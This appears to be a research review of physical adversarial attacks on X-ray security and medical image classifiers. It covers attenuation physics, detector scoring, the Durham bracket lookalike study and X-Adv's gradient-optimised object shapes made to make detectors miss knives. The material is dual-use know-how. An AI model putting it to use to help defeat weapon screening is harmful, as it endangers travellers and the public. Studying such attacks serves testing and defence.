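# Physical adversarial attacks on X-ray security and medical image classifiers

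## How X-ray images form and how image models are fooled

A physical adversarial attack on an X-ray image model is an attempt to make the model err by changing what is in the X-ray beam, without editing the stored image file. The attacker places an object in the suitcase or on the patient, and the scanner records it along with everything else. Airports, railway stations and ports X-ray luggage and cargo, and hospitals X-ray patients. In both settings, software trained on earlier scans can mark likely weapons or signs of disease. Most research on fooling image models concerns photographs. X-ray images form by a different process, so several of the best-known tricks do not work on them.

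### The attenuation law

An X-ray tube fires electrons at a metal target, typically tungsten, and the electrons give off X-rays as they brake. The rays cross the bag or the body, and sensors on the far side measure what is left. The loss of intensity on the way is called attenuation. For a beam of one energy and a uniform material it follows a short formula, the Beer–Lambert law:

I = I0·exp(−μx)

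Here I0 is the intensity entering the material, I the intensity leaving it, x the material's thickness, and μ its linear attenuation coefficient. A course text from the French imaging laboratory CREATIS derives the law from a very thin slice. The slice removes a number of photons proportional to its thickness and to the number that arrive, so μ is the share of photons that interact per unit of length. Each further slice removes the same share of the remaining photons, and summing over all slices gives the exponential. When the material varies along the path, the integral of μ over the path replaces the product μx.

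Two processes account for most of μ at the energies hospitals use. In photoelectric absorption, a photon gives all its energy to an inner electron and disappears. In Compton scattering, it knocks an outer electron loose, loses some energy and changes direction. According to the review *Pros and Cons of Dual-Energy CT Systems*, photoelectric absorption dominates at low energies and grows with the cube of the atomic number, while Compton scattering dominates at high energies and depends mainly on the material's electron density. Bone therefore stands out from soft tissue, and steel from cotton. *X-Ray Mass Attenuation Coefficients* (Hubbell and Seltzer, 1996) tabulates μ divided by density for 92 elements and 48 compounds and mixtures. Anyone who knows an object's material and thickness can use these tables to estimate the shadow it will cast.

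The simple law holds only roughly. Real tubes emit a range of energies, and μ differs for each, so using a single μ per material is an approximation, as *X-ray Image Generation as a Method of Performance Prediction for Real-Time Inspection* (2024) notes about its own imaging model. The number of photons also fluctuates randomly between measurements. The law also ignores scattered photons, which can land on the wrong sensor.

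### Where the colours come from

An X-ray beam of one energy produces a greyscale image, in which a thin sheet of metal and a thick block of plastic can look equally dark. Security scanners avoid this ambiguity by measuring at two energies. *Detection of organic materials by spectrometric radiography method* (Naydenov, 2008) describes the usual arrangement, in which a thin sensor responds to the low-energy part of the beam and lets the rest through to a thick sensor, which absorbs nearly all of it.

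Measuring at a second energy helps identify the material, because the ratio of the two μx values does not depend on thickness. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a piece of plastic has μx = 0.24 at the low energy and 0.20 at the high one, a ratio of 1.2. A piece twice as thick gives 0.48 and 0.40, so the ratio is still 1.2. A metal part with values of 2.0 and 1.0 has a ratio of 2, which also stays the same at any thickness. In practice, as Akcay and Breckon (2020) explain in their survey, *Towards Automatic Threat Detection*, the scanner estimates an effective atomic number, a single figure that represents the mixture of elements in the beam's path. A look-up table then converts that figure and the measured intensity into a colour.

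The result is pseudo-colour, which is unrelated to the item's visible colour. On the Rapiscan 620DV, a carry-on baggage scanner used in US airports, metal appears blue, organic material orange, and anything in between green. This colour scheme is the manufacturer's own. In *Toward Automatic Threat Recognition for Airport X-ray Baggage Screening*, a project funded by the US Transportation Security Administration, Liang, Sigman and colleagues (2019) used this scanner and fed their models the coloured images instead of the two raw measurements. They did so because the colours carry knowledge about materials and because coloured input was closer to the ordinary colour photographs the models had already been trained on.

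X-ray models may depend heavily on colour, but painting an object doesn't change its colour in the X-ray image. A red knife handle and a green one made of the same plastic both appear the same orange.

A second beam energy is less useful in the larger scanners used for shipping containers. *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (Rogers, Jaccard and colleagues, 2016) points out that these scanners need a far more energetic beam to get through the load, and at those energies μ changes so little with energy that noise can hide the difference between the two images.

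### Why paint disappears and overlap does not

The attenuation law also shows why a printed pattern is useless against a scanner. We can compare a hypothetical paint with μ = 0.2 per cm to thicker and denser layers.

| What the beam crosses | μx | Share of the beam that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 mm of paint | 0.002 | 99.8% |
| 1 cm of the same material | 0.2 | 82% |
| A denser layer | 1 | 37% |
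| The 1 cm block and the denser layer together | 1.2 | 30% |

The paint removes 0.2% of the beam. An ordinary greyscale picture has 256 levels, so the difference between painted and bare surface is about half a level. Random variation in the photon count can hide a difference that small. When a sensor counts N photons, the count varies by about the square root of N, so it takes about 250,000 photons per pixel to reduce the variation to 0.2%. A pattern of alternating red and blue paint of similar composition would show even less, since only the difference between the two paints counts. A coating can show up if it is thick or dense enough, but this is due to its mass and composition rather than its colour.

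A camera records light that bounces off surfaces, while an X-ray sensor records the radiation that remains after passing through the entire bag. The resulting image shows shape, thickness and material, but lacks texture. Cani, Diou and colleagues (2025), in *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques*, list this lack of texture among the reasons why automatic screening is hard even without an attacker.

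In a photograph, a book in front of a cup hides the cup, but an X-ray image shows both. Their transmissions multiply, as in the last row of the table (0.82 × 0.37 ≈ 0.30), regardless of which object is in front. An added object changes every pixel whose line of sight passes through it, including pixels that show other items above or below it. Researchers use this to make training data, pasting a scanned weapon into an image of a harmless bag by multiplying the two images pixel by pixel. Rogers and colleagues say this method follows directly from the Beer–Lambert law and assumes no scatter.

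Colours also mix. If the plastic and the metal part from the earlier example overlap, the sums are 2.24 and 1.20, and their ratio of about 1.9 matches neither material. Hossain, Mahin and colleagues (2026), in *CRaFT-XDet*, name this mixing of signals as a main difficulty for models that look for prohibited items, because the outline and material of one object blend with those of the next. Some machines take a second picture at right angles to the first, which often separates the items, but Liang and colleagues warn that neither view is informative for some orientations.

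Because objects overlap in an X-ray image, an attacker can use one object to alter the image of another without the two touching. The rest of the luggage alters the image of the attacking object in the same way, which makes the attack harder. Adding material to the beam can also only remove photons, so an added object can darken pixels but not brighten them before the software adjusts and colours the picture. A printed sticker in front of a camera can make pixels either darker or brighter.

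### Classifiers, detectors and their scores

The models in this field are classifiers and detectors. Both are usually neural networks, which are formulas with millions of numbers (weights) that are adjusted during training. A classifier assigns a label to a whole image, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" for a chest X-ray. A detector draws boxes around items and gives each box a label, such as "knife" or "firearm", and a confidence score. Baggage research has moved towards detectors because a human screener needs to know where to look.

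Researchers often score a classifier by AUC, the area under the ROC curve. The curve plots the share of positive cases the model correctly flags against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, as the flagging threshold varies. An AUC of 1 means that every positive case scores above every negative one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Detectors need a more elaborate score, because a box can have the right label but be in the wrong place. The standard score is mean average precision (mAP), which starts by comparing each predicted box with the true box that an annotator drew. Intersection over union is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union exceeds a threshold, commonly 0.5, and its label is right. Otherwise it is a false box. A real item that no correct box covers is a miss.

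Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of real items that the detector found. A detector that also reports low-confidence boxes finds more items but raises more false alarms, so average precision takes all confidence levels into account. As *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) explains, one sorts the boxes from most to least confident, adds them one at a time, and computes precision and recall after each. Plotting precision against recall gives a curve. To remove its dips, one replaces each precision with the highest precision found at that recall or higher. The area under the curve is the average precision for one class, and the mean over all classes is mAP.

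Suppose a test set contains four knives and the detector returns five boxes. In order of confidence, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. After two boxes, the detector has found half the knives with a precision of 1. After four boxes, it has found three quarters of them with a precision of 0.75. It never finds the last knife. The area under the precision-recall curve is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.69, or 69 on the 0 to 100 scale.

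Real scores vary widely with the test. Liang and colleagues' most accurate model scored 94 across four kinds of threat, with above 98 on bottles of liquid but only 82 on sharp objects. They had packed the bags themselves, with far more weapons than screeners find at any airport. Cani and colleagues compared ten detectors on six public sets of scans, and the best averaged about 83. It scored only 65 on a set that used one scanner for training and another for testing. Scores also depend on how closely the predicted box must overlap the true one. On a set of knives and scissors, the same detector scored 93 when an overlap of 0.5 was enough, but 42 when averaged over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. A score after an attack is therefore of little use without a score from before it on the same images and under the same rules.

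### The gradient that finds an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer. The usual way to find one uses techniques from model training.

During training, a loss function measures how wrong the model's output is. The computer works out the gradient, meaning how much the loss would rise or fall for a tiny change in each weight, and then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker leaves the weights as they are and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels. Moving the pixels in the direction that raises the loss makes the model more wrong. The simplest version does it in one step:

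x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL)

where x is the image, L the loss for the correct label, and ε the largest change allowed per pixel. Each pixel goes up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. This is an untargeted attack, satisfied with any wrong answer. For a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance and lowers the loss for that label.

Such small changes matter because their effects can add up across many pixels. A simple example is a model whose score is a weighted sum of 50,000 pixels, where changing any pixel by one grey level shifts the score by 0.01, up or down. Random noise of one grey level per pixel mostly cancels out and moves the score by about 2. If every change goes in the harmful direction, the shifts add up to 500, though a viewer would hardly see a difference between the two pictures. Deep networks are not simple sums, and the gradient is accurate only near the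 starting image, so stronger methods take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, dates the gradient method to 2013, when two research groups found it independently. Spam filters had run into adversarial examples about a decade earlier. Nobody has fully settled why networks are so easy to mislead. One explanation that NIST cites is that they rely on features which do predict the label but mean nothing to a human eye. (A related weakness needs no attacker at all: the shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real link to it.)

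### When the attacker cannot see the model

The calculation above needs the model's formula and weights. An attack designed with full access to both is called a white-box attack. Few real attackers have this access, and NIST calls the assumption very strong. It says such attacks are still worth studying because they show testers how a system holds up in the worst case.

A black-box attack doesn't require access to the model's internals. Some black-box methods send the model many altered images and use its outputs to work out which changes help fool it. NIST reports that recent methods of this kind often need fewer than 1,000 queries. That is easy with a model that answers over the internet, but it would be much harder to send 1,000 suitcases through a checkpoint and find out how the software classified each one.

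The other route is to use a surrogate, a model that the attacker can inspect, in place of the target. The attacker trains or downloads a model for the same task and designs a white-box attack on it. If the attack also works on the target, researchers say that it transfers. This happens often enough to be a concern, apparently because models trained on the same task learn similar boundaries between classes. NIST names two factors that affect transfer, the target's own vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity, but neither guarantees that an attack will work. Surrogates are equally useful for defence, because outside testers can seldom inspect a commercial scanner's model either.

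Attackers in the field often use simpler methods. In one case that NIST recounts, researchers looked through 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing filter had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images by hand, and none had used a gradient.

### From the image file to the physical object

Digital attacks change the stored image. The attacker can set every pixel separately, even to values no real scene would produce, but needs access to the file somewhere between the scanner and the model. A physical attack changes the scene or the sensor, so it doesn't require access to the file, but it has to work despite everything that affects the image as it forms. Those factors are distance, angle and lighting for a camera, and the way the bag lies on the belt and whatever else is packed in it for a baggage scanner.

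The best-known physical attack in visible light is the adversarial patch, a small optimised region that changes a model's output on many images. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped the requirement that the change be invisible and designed a round, gaudy sticker that makes classifiers output "toaster". In their demonstration, a standard classifier labelled a scene of a banana and a notebook on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence. Placing the sticker on the table changed the label to "toaster", with 99% confidence.

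To design the patch, they pasted it into many different photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, and used gradients to raise the average score for "toaster" over all of them:

p̂ = argmaxₚ E[log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))]

A is the operation that pastes patch p into image x at location l after transformation t, ŷ is the label the attacker wants, and E is the average over random images, locations and transformations. A patch that works only on one background or at one angle scores badly on this average, so the optimisation favours patterns that work nearly anywhere. Brown and colleagues think the patch works because a classifier must give one label to an image that may contain several things, so it learns to detect whichever stands out most, and the patch stands out more than any real object.

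The researchers trained one patch on five models together and tested it on the same five. For a black-box test, they trained another on four models and tested it on a fifth that they had not used in training. A plain photograph of a toaster served as the control and did much worse than the optimised patches. The evidence for the printed sticker is weaker, because the success rates come from patches pasted into images by computer, with 400 images for each patch size, and the physical test was a demonstration without a success rate. The printed patch had some effect on a third-party phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

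A scanner would record almost nothing of that sticker in a suitcase, because its design is entirely in the ink, and ink lets through 99.8% of the X-rays (see the table). The same method still applies to X-rays. The attacker picks a physical property they can control, works out how it affects the image, and averages over the conditions it will meet. Colour no longer works, so *X-Adv* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) optimised an object's shape instead. The attenuation law suits this because it is smooth. A slightly thicker object gives a slightly darker pixel, by an amount that can be calculated, so a gradient can run from the model's error back through the pixels to the object.

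### A missed item or a false alarm

An attack can fool a model into two kinds of error. One is a missed item, where the model fails to report something that is there, such as when it draws no box around a knife or labels a chest X-ray with pneumonia as normal. The other is a false alarm, where the model reports something that is not there. A smuggler wants a missed item, while a false alarm might suit someone who wants to slow a checkpoint down or draw attention to another person's bag. In a hospital, a false alarm could lead to needless tests.

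Prohibited items are so rare that even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real finds. In SIXray, a public collection of about a million scans from subway stations, fewer than 1% of the images show a prohibited item. Suppose a detector finds every item in 100,000 such bags and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. Staff would face roughly 2,000 false alarms for about 850 real finds. An attack that raised the false-alarm rate to 10% would give them nearly 10,000, and they would probably start to let flagged bags through unchecked.

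The same patch can cause different errors in different models. The toaster sticker makes a classifier report a toaster instead of the banana, which is both a missed item and a false alarm. Brown and colleagues expected a detector to draw a box around the sticker and label it "toaster", but still find the banana. That false alarm would not help a smuggler, because no item would be missed. A detector can also find an item but label it wrongly. If it draws a box around a knife and labels it "scissors", this counts as an error under mAP, but the box still shows the screener the right place, and the screener may well open the bag.

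mAP also doesn't distinguish missed knives from false alarms, even though a missed knife goes through security and a false alarm only takes up a minute of a screener's time. In the earlier example with four knives, the detector scored 69. If an attack makes it miss the third knife it had found, the score falls to 50. If an attack instead leaves the knife detections unchanged and adds one very confident false box at the top of the list, the score falls to 48.

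## Metal brackets that look like firearms to a detector

An object can cause a false alarm without any optimisation if it looks like a weapon. A harmless L-shaped metal bracket, for example, can resemble a gun in an X-ray image. Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues at Durham University tested this in *Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). They scanned bags containing such brackets and measured how often detectors trained on real weapons reported the brackets as weapons.

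The study calls the brackets adversarial objects, although their design did not use gradients. The term fits in the broad sense that the brackets were made to mislead a model. They might also mislead a person, at least at first glance, but the study did not test human screeners.

### Three detectors and three scanners

The researchers compared three detector designs. Faster R-CNN works in two stages, first proposing regions of the image that may contain an item, then labeling each region and correcting its box. Mask R-CNN adds an output that marks which pixels belong to the item. RetinaNet works in a single stage, and its loss function gives less weight to background regions that are easy to classify, which far outnumber the weapons. The researchers built each design on two versions of ResNet, a standard image network, with 50 and 101 layers.

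They trained every model separately on two sets of scans. The first has about 7,600 images of firearms, firearm parts and knives in staged cabin bags, from a Smiths Detection scanner. The second has 5,083 images of firearms and knives from SIXray, the subway collection, taken with a Nuctech scanner.

The brackets were in a third set, which the researchers used only for testing. It has 200 images of bags with a bracket and 200 of bags with a real weapon, each packed among ordinary belongings. The scans came from a machine by a third maker, Gilardoni.

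In this test, the researchers counted a correct detection whenever a model reported any weapon in a bag that held a real one, even if it called a knife a firearm. They counted any weapon reported in a bag with a bracket as a false alarm.

### What the detectors made of the brackets

These are the results that Gaus and colleagues report for the 101-layer models:

| Detector | Scanner behind the training images | Real weapons found | Bracket bags flagged | Accuracy |
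|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Smiths | 81.0% | 11.5% | 84.75% |
| Mask R-CNN | Smiths | 80.0% | 12.5% | 83.75% |
| RetinaNet | Smiths | 80.0% | 20.6% | 79.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | Nuctech | 63.5% | 10.0% | 76.75% |
| Mask R-CNN | Nuctech | 70.5% | 13.5% | 78.5% |
| RetinaNet | Nuctech | 40.5% | 5.0% | 67.75% |

The model in the first row has the best accuracy of all twelve. It had reached 99.96% on ordinary test images from the Smiths scanner. Its 50-layer version found more of the real weapons (85.5%) but also flagged 21% of the bags with brackets.

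The paper's abstract and conclusion both present a false-positive rate "as low as 5%" as promising. That rate comes from the model in the last row, which detected only 40.5% of real weapons. A detector that never draws a box would have a false-positive rate of zero, so the 5% means little without the detection rate. In general, the models that mistook fewer brackets for weapons also detected fewer real weapons.

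The detector sometimes mistook the brackets for knives instead of guns. The paper shows six mistaken boxes, and four of them are labelled "knife", with confidence scores up to 0.91. According to Gaus and colleagues, a bracket can look like a firearm, a firearm part or a knife depending on the angle of view.

Small differences between the rows are probably noise. A rate of 11.5% is 23 bags out of 200, and with so few bags the true rate could easily be anywhere from 8% to 17%. The first two rows differ by two bags. The paper doesn't give the number of different brackets, and if the same few appear in many images, the uncertainty is larger.

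### Was it the brackets or the scanner?

Gaus and colleagues blame the brackets for the fall in accuracy from over 99% to 84.75%, but their own figures don't support this for most of the errors. On the 400 test images, the best model made 61 errors: it missed 38 real weapons and raised 23 false alarms. By the paper's description, the brackets were only in bags without a real weapon, so they can't have caused the 38 misses. Misses made up an even larger share of the errors for the RetinaNet model with the 5% false-positive rate, which had 119 misses and 10 false alarms.

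Something else about the third set must have made the weapons harder to find. On ordinary images from the Smiths scanner, the best model had missed only about 0.1% of weapons. The change of scanner is an obvious possible cause, because the models had not been trained on any images from a Gilardoni machine. But the researchers also packed new bags, perhaps with different weapons, and the results don't show how much each change contributed.

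The brackets are a better explanation for the false alarms, and the six published examples show that they caused at least some. But the study lacks a control, because the researchers did not report how often the models raised a false alarm on harmless Gilardoni scans without a bracket. A weapon box anywhere in the image counted as a false alarm, so a shoe or a charger may have triggered some of the 23.

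The near-zero false-positive rates on ordinary test data can't fill this gap because, according to the paper's description, every image in the two training collections contains a weapon or part of one. A false positive there is probably a wrong label, and can't be an alarm on a harmless bag.

A cleaner test would scan the same bags on one machine with a bracket, with a similar amount of metal in another shape, and with neither. Comparing the first two would show whether the L shape matters or whether any solid piece of metal would cause the same errors. No later study seems to have done this. Research on physical attacks moved on to optimised shapes, and the 2026 review of the field by Hossain and colleagues gives only one example of a physical attack, the optimised objects of *X-Adv*.

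### Moving a detector to another scanner

The Durham study has some evidence on how much of the drop could come from the scanner alone, because the researchers also tested each 101-layer model on the other training collection. Changing the scanner made little difference to Faster R-CNN. When trained on Smiths images and tested on Nuctech images, it scored an mAP of 85 on firearms and knives, compared with 86 for the model trained on Nuctech images. In the other direction it scored 91, compared with 88 for the model trained on Smiths images. Mask R-CNN and RetinaNet each lost about five points on the Smiths images when they had been trained on Nuctech ones.

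Gaus and colleagues saw this as a "remarkable degree of generalisability", but later results suggest that generalisation depends heavily on the machines and the items. The change to a Gilardoni machine could therefore explain why the best model missed 19% of the weapons.

In *On the impact of using X-ray energy response imagery for object detection* (2021), Bhowmik, Gaus and Breckon, all from the same group, later trained detectors on scans from the same model of Gilardoni machine and tested them on scans from two others. They looked only at laptops, which are large and easy to recognise. A detector called CARAFE scored 77 on Gilardoni images and 78 on Smiths images, but only 48 on images from the Rapiscan 620DV. Training it on the raw energy measurements as well as the coloured pictures raised the Smiths score to 84 and the Rapiscan score to 61. The Rapiscan set had only 107 images, and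 the bracket test used Gilardoni images for testing rather than training. Still, the results show that the effect of changing scanners can range from negligible to a loss of more than a third of the score.

Tao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Endogenous Shift for Cross-Domain Detection*, made a dataset for this problem. It contains 14,219 images of ten kinds of everyday item, taken on three X-ray machines that differ in hardware and wear. The differences are usually hard for a person to see. Researchers train a detector on one machine's images and test it on another's, which gives six train-test pairs.

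Faster R-CNN, the best of the Durham detectors, does badly on this collection. *ALDI-ray* (Heidari, Wang and Zuo, 2025) lists scores for the detector between 31 and 46, with an average of 40. It scored 87 on laptops but only 16.5 on knives. A method that also learns from unlabelled images from the new machine raised the average to 56 with the same underlying image network, and raised the knife score to 41. Newer detectors score higher even without unlabelled images. The best of Cani and colleagues' ten detectors averaged 65 on the same collection, with scores from 56 to 70 depending on the pair of machines, and the weakest averaged 42. Neither group gives scores for training and testing on the same machine, so the exact drop caused by changing machines is unknown, but the 16-point gain from unlabelled images suggests that it is large.

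Moving to a different collection of images, where the bags and weapons differ as well as the scanners, can be harder still. *STING-BEE* (2025) reports a best mAP of 30 among a range of models trained on one collection and tested on a mixture of two others. That score is for naming the items in an image without drawing boxes, so it isn't directly comparable with the other scores. In November 2026, Hossain and colleagues still called generalisation across scanners a critical challenge.

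The scanner could therefore plausibly account for many of the 38 missed weapons, especially if most were knives, but Gaus and colleagues don't break the misses down by type.

A surrogate trained on public scans has probably learned from a different machine than the checkpoint's model. Because performance changes so much between machines, attacks developed on the surrogate may not transfer to that model. A lookalike avoids part of this problem because it doesn't have to target a particular model. It relies on the outline of a weapon, which any weapon detector has to learn in some form. Models from both training collections flagged some of the brackets, though the paper doesn't show whether they flagged the same ones.

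### What false alarms cost a checkpoint

The brackets are a weak way to disrupt a checkpoint. The best model flagged about one in nine bags containing brackets, and the worst flagged one in five. The result may matter more for ordinary screening, since plenty of innocent luggage contains metal parts with simple shapes. A detector trained on such parts, labeled as harmless, might learn to ignore them, but the Durham group didn't try this.

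Every percentage point of false alarms in checked baggage screening costs the US government millions of dollars a year, according to a Transportation Security Administration estimate cited in a 2013 report by the US National Academies. Most of that money pays for staff to inspect flagged bags further. The rest includes the equipment that separates and tracks the bags and the secure areas where staff open them. The estimate is for explosives scanners that take three-dimensional images. A false weapon alarm on a cabin bag can cost less, since a screener may recognise a bracket on the screen and let the bag go.

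A more serious problem is that staff who see many false alarms may begin to ignore alarms altogether, which Huegli (2021) calls the cry-wolf effect in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*. In a simulated task, 122 airport screeners worked with an automatic explosives detector whose reliability the researchers varied. The screeners' response depended on the share of alarms that were correct. When that share was 30% and the false-alarm rate was 20%, they ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets.

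A real checkpoint can reach 30% with far fewer false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 2% was enough in the earlier example of 100,000 subway bags. If a tenth of the harmless bags also contained a bracket, and the detector flagged 11.5% of those, false alarms would rise from about 2,000 to 2,900, and the share of alarms that are right would fall to about 23%. An attacker would need to put brackets in nearly 10,000 bags to achieve this, but an object that set off the alarm every time would have the same effect in only about 1,000.

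Screeners may not respond to weapon alarms in the same way. Explosives often have no telltale shape, so a screener has little to check the alarm against, whereas a gun is usually recognisable once a box marks where to look. CASRA (2025), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, ran an eye-tracking experiment with automatic weapon detection in cabin baggage. It wanted to find out, among other things, whether screeners pay less attention when the software is on and what happens when the software misses a weapon. CASRA had not yet analysed the data when it announced the experiment in June 2025.

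## Optimising an object's shape through a simulated scanner

The Durham brackets already resembled a weapon in shape. A computer can instead search for a shape by changing an object in small steps, each of which makes a detector's answer more wrong. Liu and colleagues did this in X-Adv, a method they presented at USENIX Security in August 2023. Their objects are meant to make a detector mislabel or miss a real knife in the same bag, rather than to imitate a weapon.

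To use gradients, Liu and colleagues needed a formula for every step from the object's shape to the detector's output. The detector is already such a formula, but they note that a commercial scanner's imaging process is confidential and differs from machine to machine. So they wrote a scanner simulator, a program that turns a 3D shape into an X-ray image and lets gradients pass through it.

### From a mesh to a loss and back

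X-Adv represents the object as a mesh, a closed surface of small triangles. Each corner of a triangle (a vertex) has three coordinates, and the attack changes only these coordinates.

The simulator first turns the mesh into a thickness map, in which each pixel records how much material the beam crosses at that point. Liu and colleagues take the thickness from the vertices' coordinates along the beam, which amounts to treating all rays as parallel. Shetty, Birkhold and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning compatible Differentiable X-ray Projections for Inverse Rendering*, give a more general calculation, which they designed for meshes of human anatomy. They follow a ray to a sensor pixel and measure the distance from that pixel to every surface the ray crosses. The distance counts as positive where the ray enters the material and negative where it leaves:

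t = d₁ − d₂ + d₃ − d₄

If a ray crosses two parts of an object, with surfaces 10, 8, 5 and 4 units from the pixel, it passes through (10 − 8) + (5 − 4) = 3 units of material. Moving an entry surface one unit away from the pixel adds one unit of thickness, and moving an exit surface the same way removes one. The gradient of thickness with respect to a surface's distance from the pixel is therefore +1 for entry surfaces and −1 for exit surfaces.

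Next, a curve converts thickness into a pixel value:

g(t) = a·exp(−b·t) + q

The exponential term is the attenuation law. The constants a and q come from assuming, based on scanner vendors' knowledge, that the displayed colour changes linearly with intensity. All three constants depend on the material. To find them, the researchers scanned samples of known thickness on a commercial machine and fitted the curve to the colours in the images. For one material, the hue did not change with thickness, and the curve accounted for 99% of the variation in saturation and 98% of the variation in brightness. A neural network could have replaced the curve but would have needed far more training samples. A scanner with a different colour scheme would need its own constants.

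The simulator then multiplies the result, pixel by pixel, into an existing scan of a packed bag, as *STING-BEE* did with greyscale images. Multiplying colour images is a rougher approximation, because a real scanner assigns colour only after the beam has passed through everything in its path.

Finally, a surrogate detector processes the combined image. The loss measures errors in its class labels but not in its bounding boxes. Standard software for training neural networks computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the vertices, working back through the pixels, the curve and the thickness map. Each vertex then moves slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and the cycle repeats.

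Liu and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to search for the object's placement in the bag. This method works by trial and error and needs no gradient from the image to the position.

### Why very thick material gives almost no gradient

The effect of moving one vertex on the loss is a product of three terms, by the chain rule:

dL/dv = dL/dI × dI/dt × dt/dv

Here v is the vertex's position, t the thickness above one pixel, I the brightness of that pixel and L the loss. This example uses a simplified curve, I = exp(−t), and invented numbers. The detector's loss rises by 2 for each unit the pixel darkens, so dL/dI = −2. Moving the vertex by one unit adds half a unit of thickness, so dt/dv = 0.5.

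At t = 1, the slope is dI/dt = −0.37, and the product is −2 × −0.37 × 0.5 = 0.37. At t = 5, the slope is −0.007, and the product is 0.007. The detector is equally sensitive to the pixel in both cases, but the gradient is about 55 times smaller under the thicker material.

The gradient is small because the pixel is already almost black. In a picture with 256 grey levels, going from t = 1 to t = 2 darkens the pixel by about 59 levels, while going from t = 5 to t = 6 darkens it by one. A much thinner shape might fool the detector far better, but the gradient only measures the effect of small changes, so it barely reflects this. Dense luggage in the same line of sight also shrinks the gradient. If the other items let through only 1% of the beam, the gradient for the object is 1% of what it would be in an empty bag.

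### The objective and the smoothness penalty

Following the gradient alone could pull single vertices far out of place and leave a surface of spikes. Liu and colleagues add a penalty against this. In general form, the attack looks for the vertices V that maximise

L(f(B ⊙ g(t(V))), y) − β·S(V)

B is the scan of the bag, ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, f is the surrogate detector, y stands for the correct labels, and β sets the weight of the penalty S. (The paper joins the two terms with a plus sign, but the penalty can restrain the shape only if it counts against the attack.) The penalty is

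S(V) = (1/n)·Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖Δvᵢ − Δvⱼ‖²

where n is a normalising count, Δvᵢ is how far vertex i has moved from its starting position, and j runs over the vertices connected to i. It compares the movements of neighbours rather than their positions. Consider three vertices in a row. If all three move by 2 units, the double sum is 0, because they have moved together. If only the middle one moves by 2, each of the two connections contributes 4 in both directions, and the sum is 16. If the outer ones move by 1 and the middle one by 2, the sum is 4. A gentle bump therefore costs a quarter as much as a spike of the same height.

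This keeps the shape close to something a 3D printer can make but doesn't guarantee that it can be printed, because the formula has no term for walls that are too thin or surfaces that pass through each other. In *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) attacked models for ordinary photographs and used several separate constraints, including one against surfaces that intersect themselves.

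### Adversarial meshes before X-Adv

The smoothness penalty and the idea of passing a gradient back to the vertices both come from work on ordinary images. *MeshAdv* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2018) is the direct predecessor, and Liu and colleagues credit it for the penalty. It changed the shapes of 3D models of aeroplanes, bicycles, chairs and other objects with a plain, uniform surface. It connected the shape to the classifier through a differentiable renderer, a program that draws a 3D scene and calculates how each pixel would change with the scene. A similar attack in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2018) changed lighting as well as geometry.

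With a fixed camera and fixed lighting, Xiao and colleagues could make two classifiers give a wrong label of their choice in almost 100% of cases. The changes were so slight that people still recognised the objects in 99% of trials. From new viewpoints, the attack succeeded in 28% to 79% of cases, depending on the range of angles and the number of views used in the optimisation.

They also tested what happens when the renderer is inaccurate, which matters more for X-Adv. They designed meshes with a fast, simple renderer and then rendered them with Mitsuba, a slower program that models light more realistically. About 60% of the meshes still caused a wrong label, but rarely the one the researchers had aimed for. An error in a scanner simulator could weaken an X-ray attack in the same way.

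Simulating a photograph is in one respect harder than simulating an X-ray. The survey *Advances in Neural 3D Mesh Texturing* (2026) describes sudden changes in which surface is visible as a central difficulty for differentiable renderers. When one surface moves in front of another, the pixel jumps from one colour to the other, which gives no useful gradient. In an X-ray image no surface hides another, so most pixels change gradually. Jumps remain only where the object's thickness changes abruptly, such as at the side of a box parallel to the beam.

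Other researchers had already adapted adversarial meshes to LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and doesn't record colour. Many self-driving cars use it. In *Adversarial Objects Against LiDAR-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), a 3D-printed object went undetected in all 36 frames recorded from a moving car. *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection* (2020) adds a useful control, in which a random object used in place of the optimised one reduced detection only slightly. X-Adv has a similar control, but its result is less clear-cut.

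### Simulated X-rays built for surgery

Long before this, medical researchers were simulating X-rays to help surgeons navigate during operations. Surgeons sometimes work from live X-ray images, which are flat, and a computer can align these with a 3D CT scan taken before the operation. It estimates the camera's position, uses the CT scan to simulate the X-ray image from there, compares the result with the real image, and improves the estimate.

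Many of these simulators use Siddon's method, which treats each ray as a straight line through a grid of small cubes. It multiplies each cube's attenuation value by the length of the ray inside that cube and adds up the results. *Synthetic Data in Radiological Imaging* (2024) points out that more realistic simulators are slower because they include more physics.

For years, most of these programs offered no easy way to get gradients. The alternative was to estimate them by changing each parameter slightly and simulating the image again. *Fast Auto-Differentiable Digitally Reconstructed Radiographs for Solving Inverse Problems in Intraoperative Imaging* (Gopalakrishnan and Golland, 2022) rewrote Siddon's method in software that calculates gradients automatically. This took 35 milliseconds, compared with 400 for the estimate. That comparison involved only a handful of parameters for the camera's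 position and angle. A mesh has three coordinates for every vertex, so estimating its gradient this way would be far slower.

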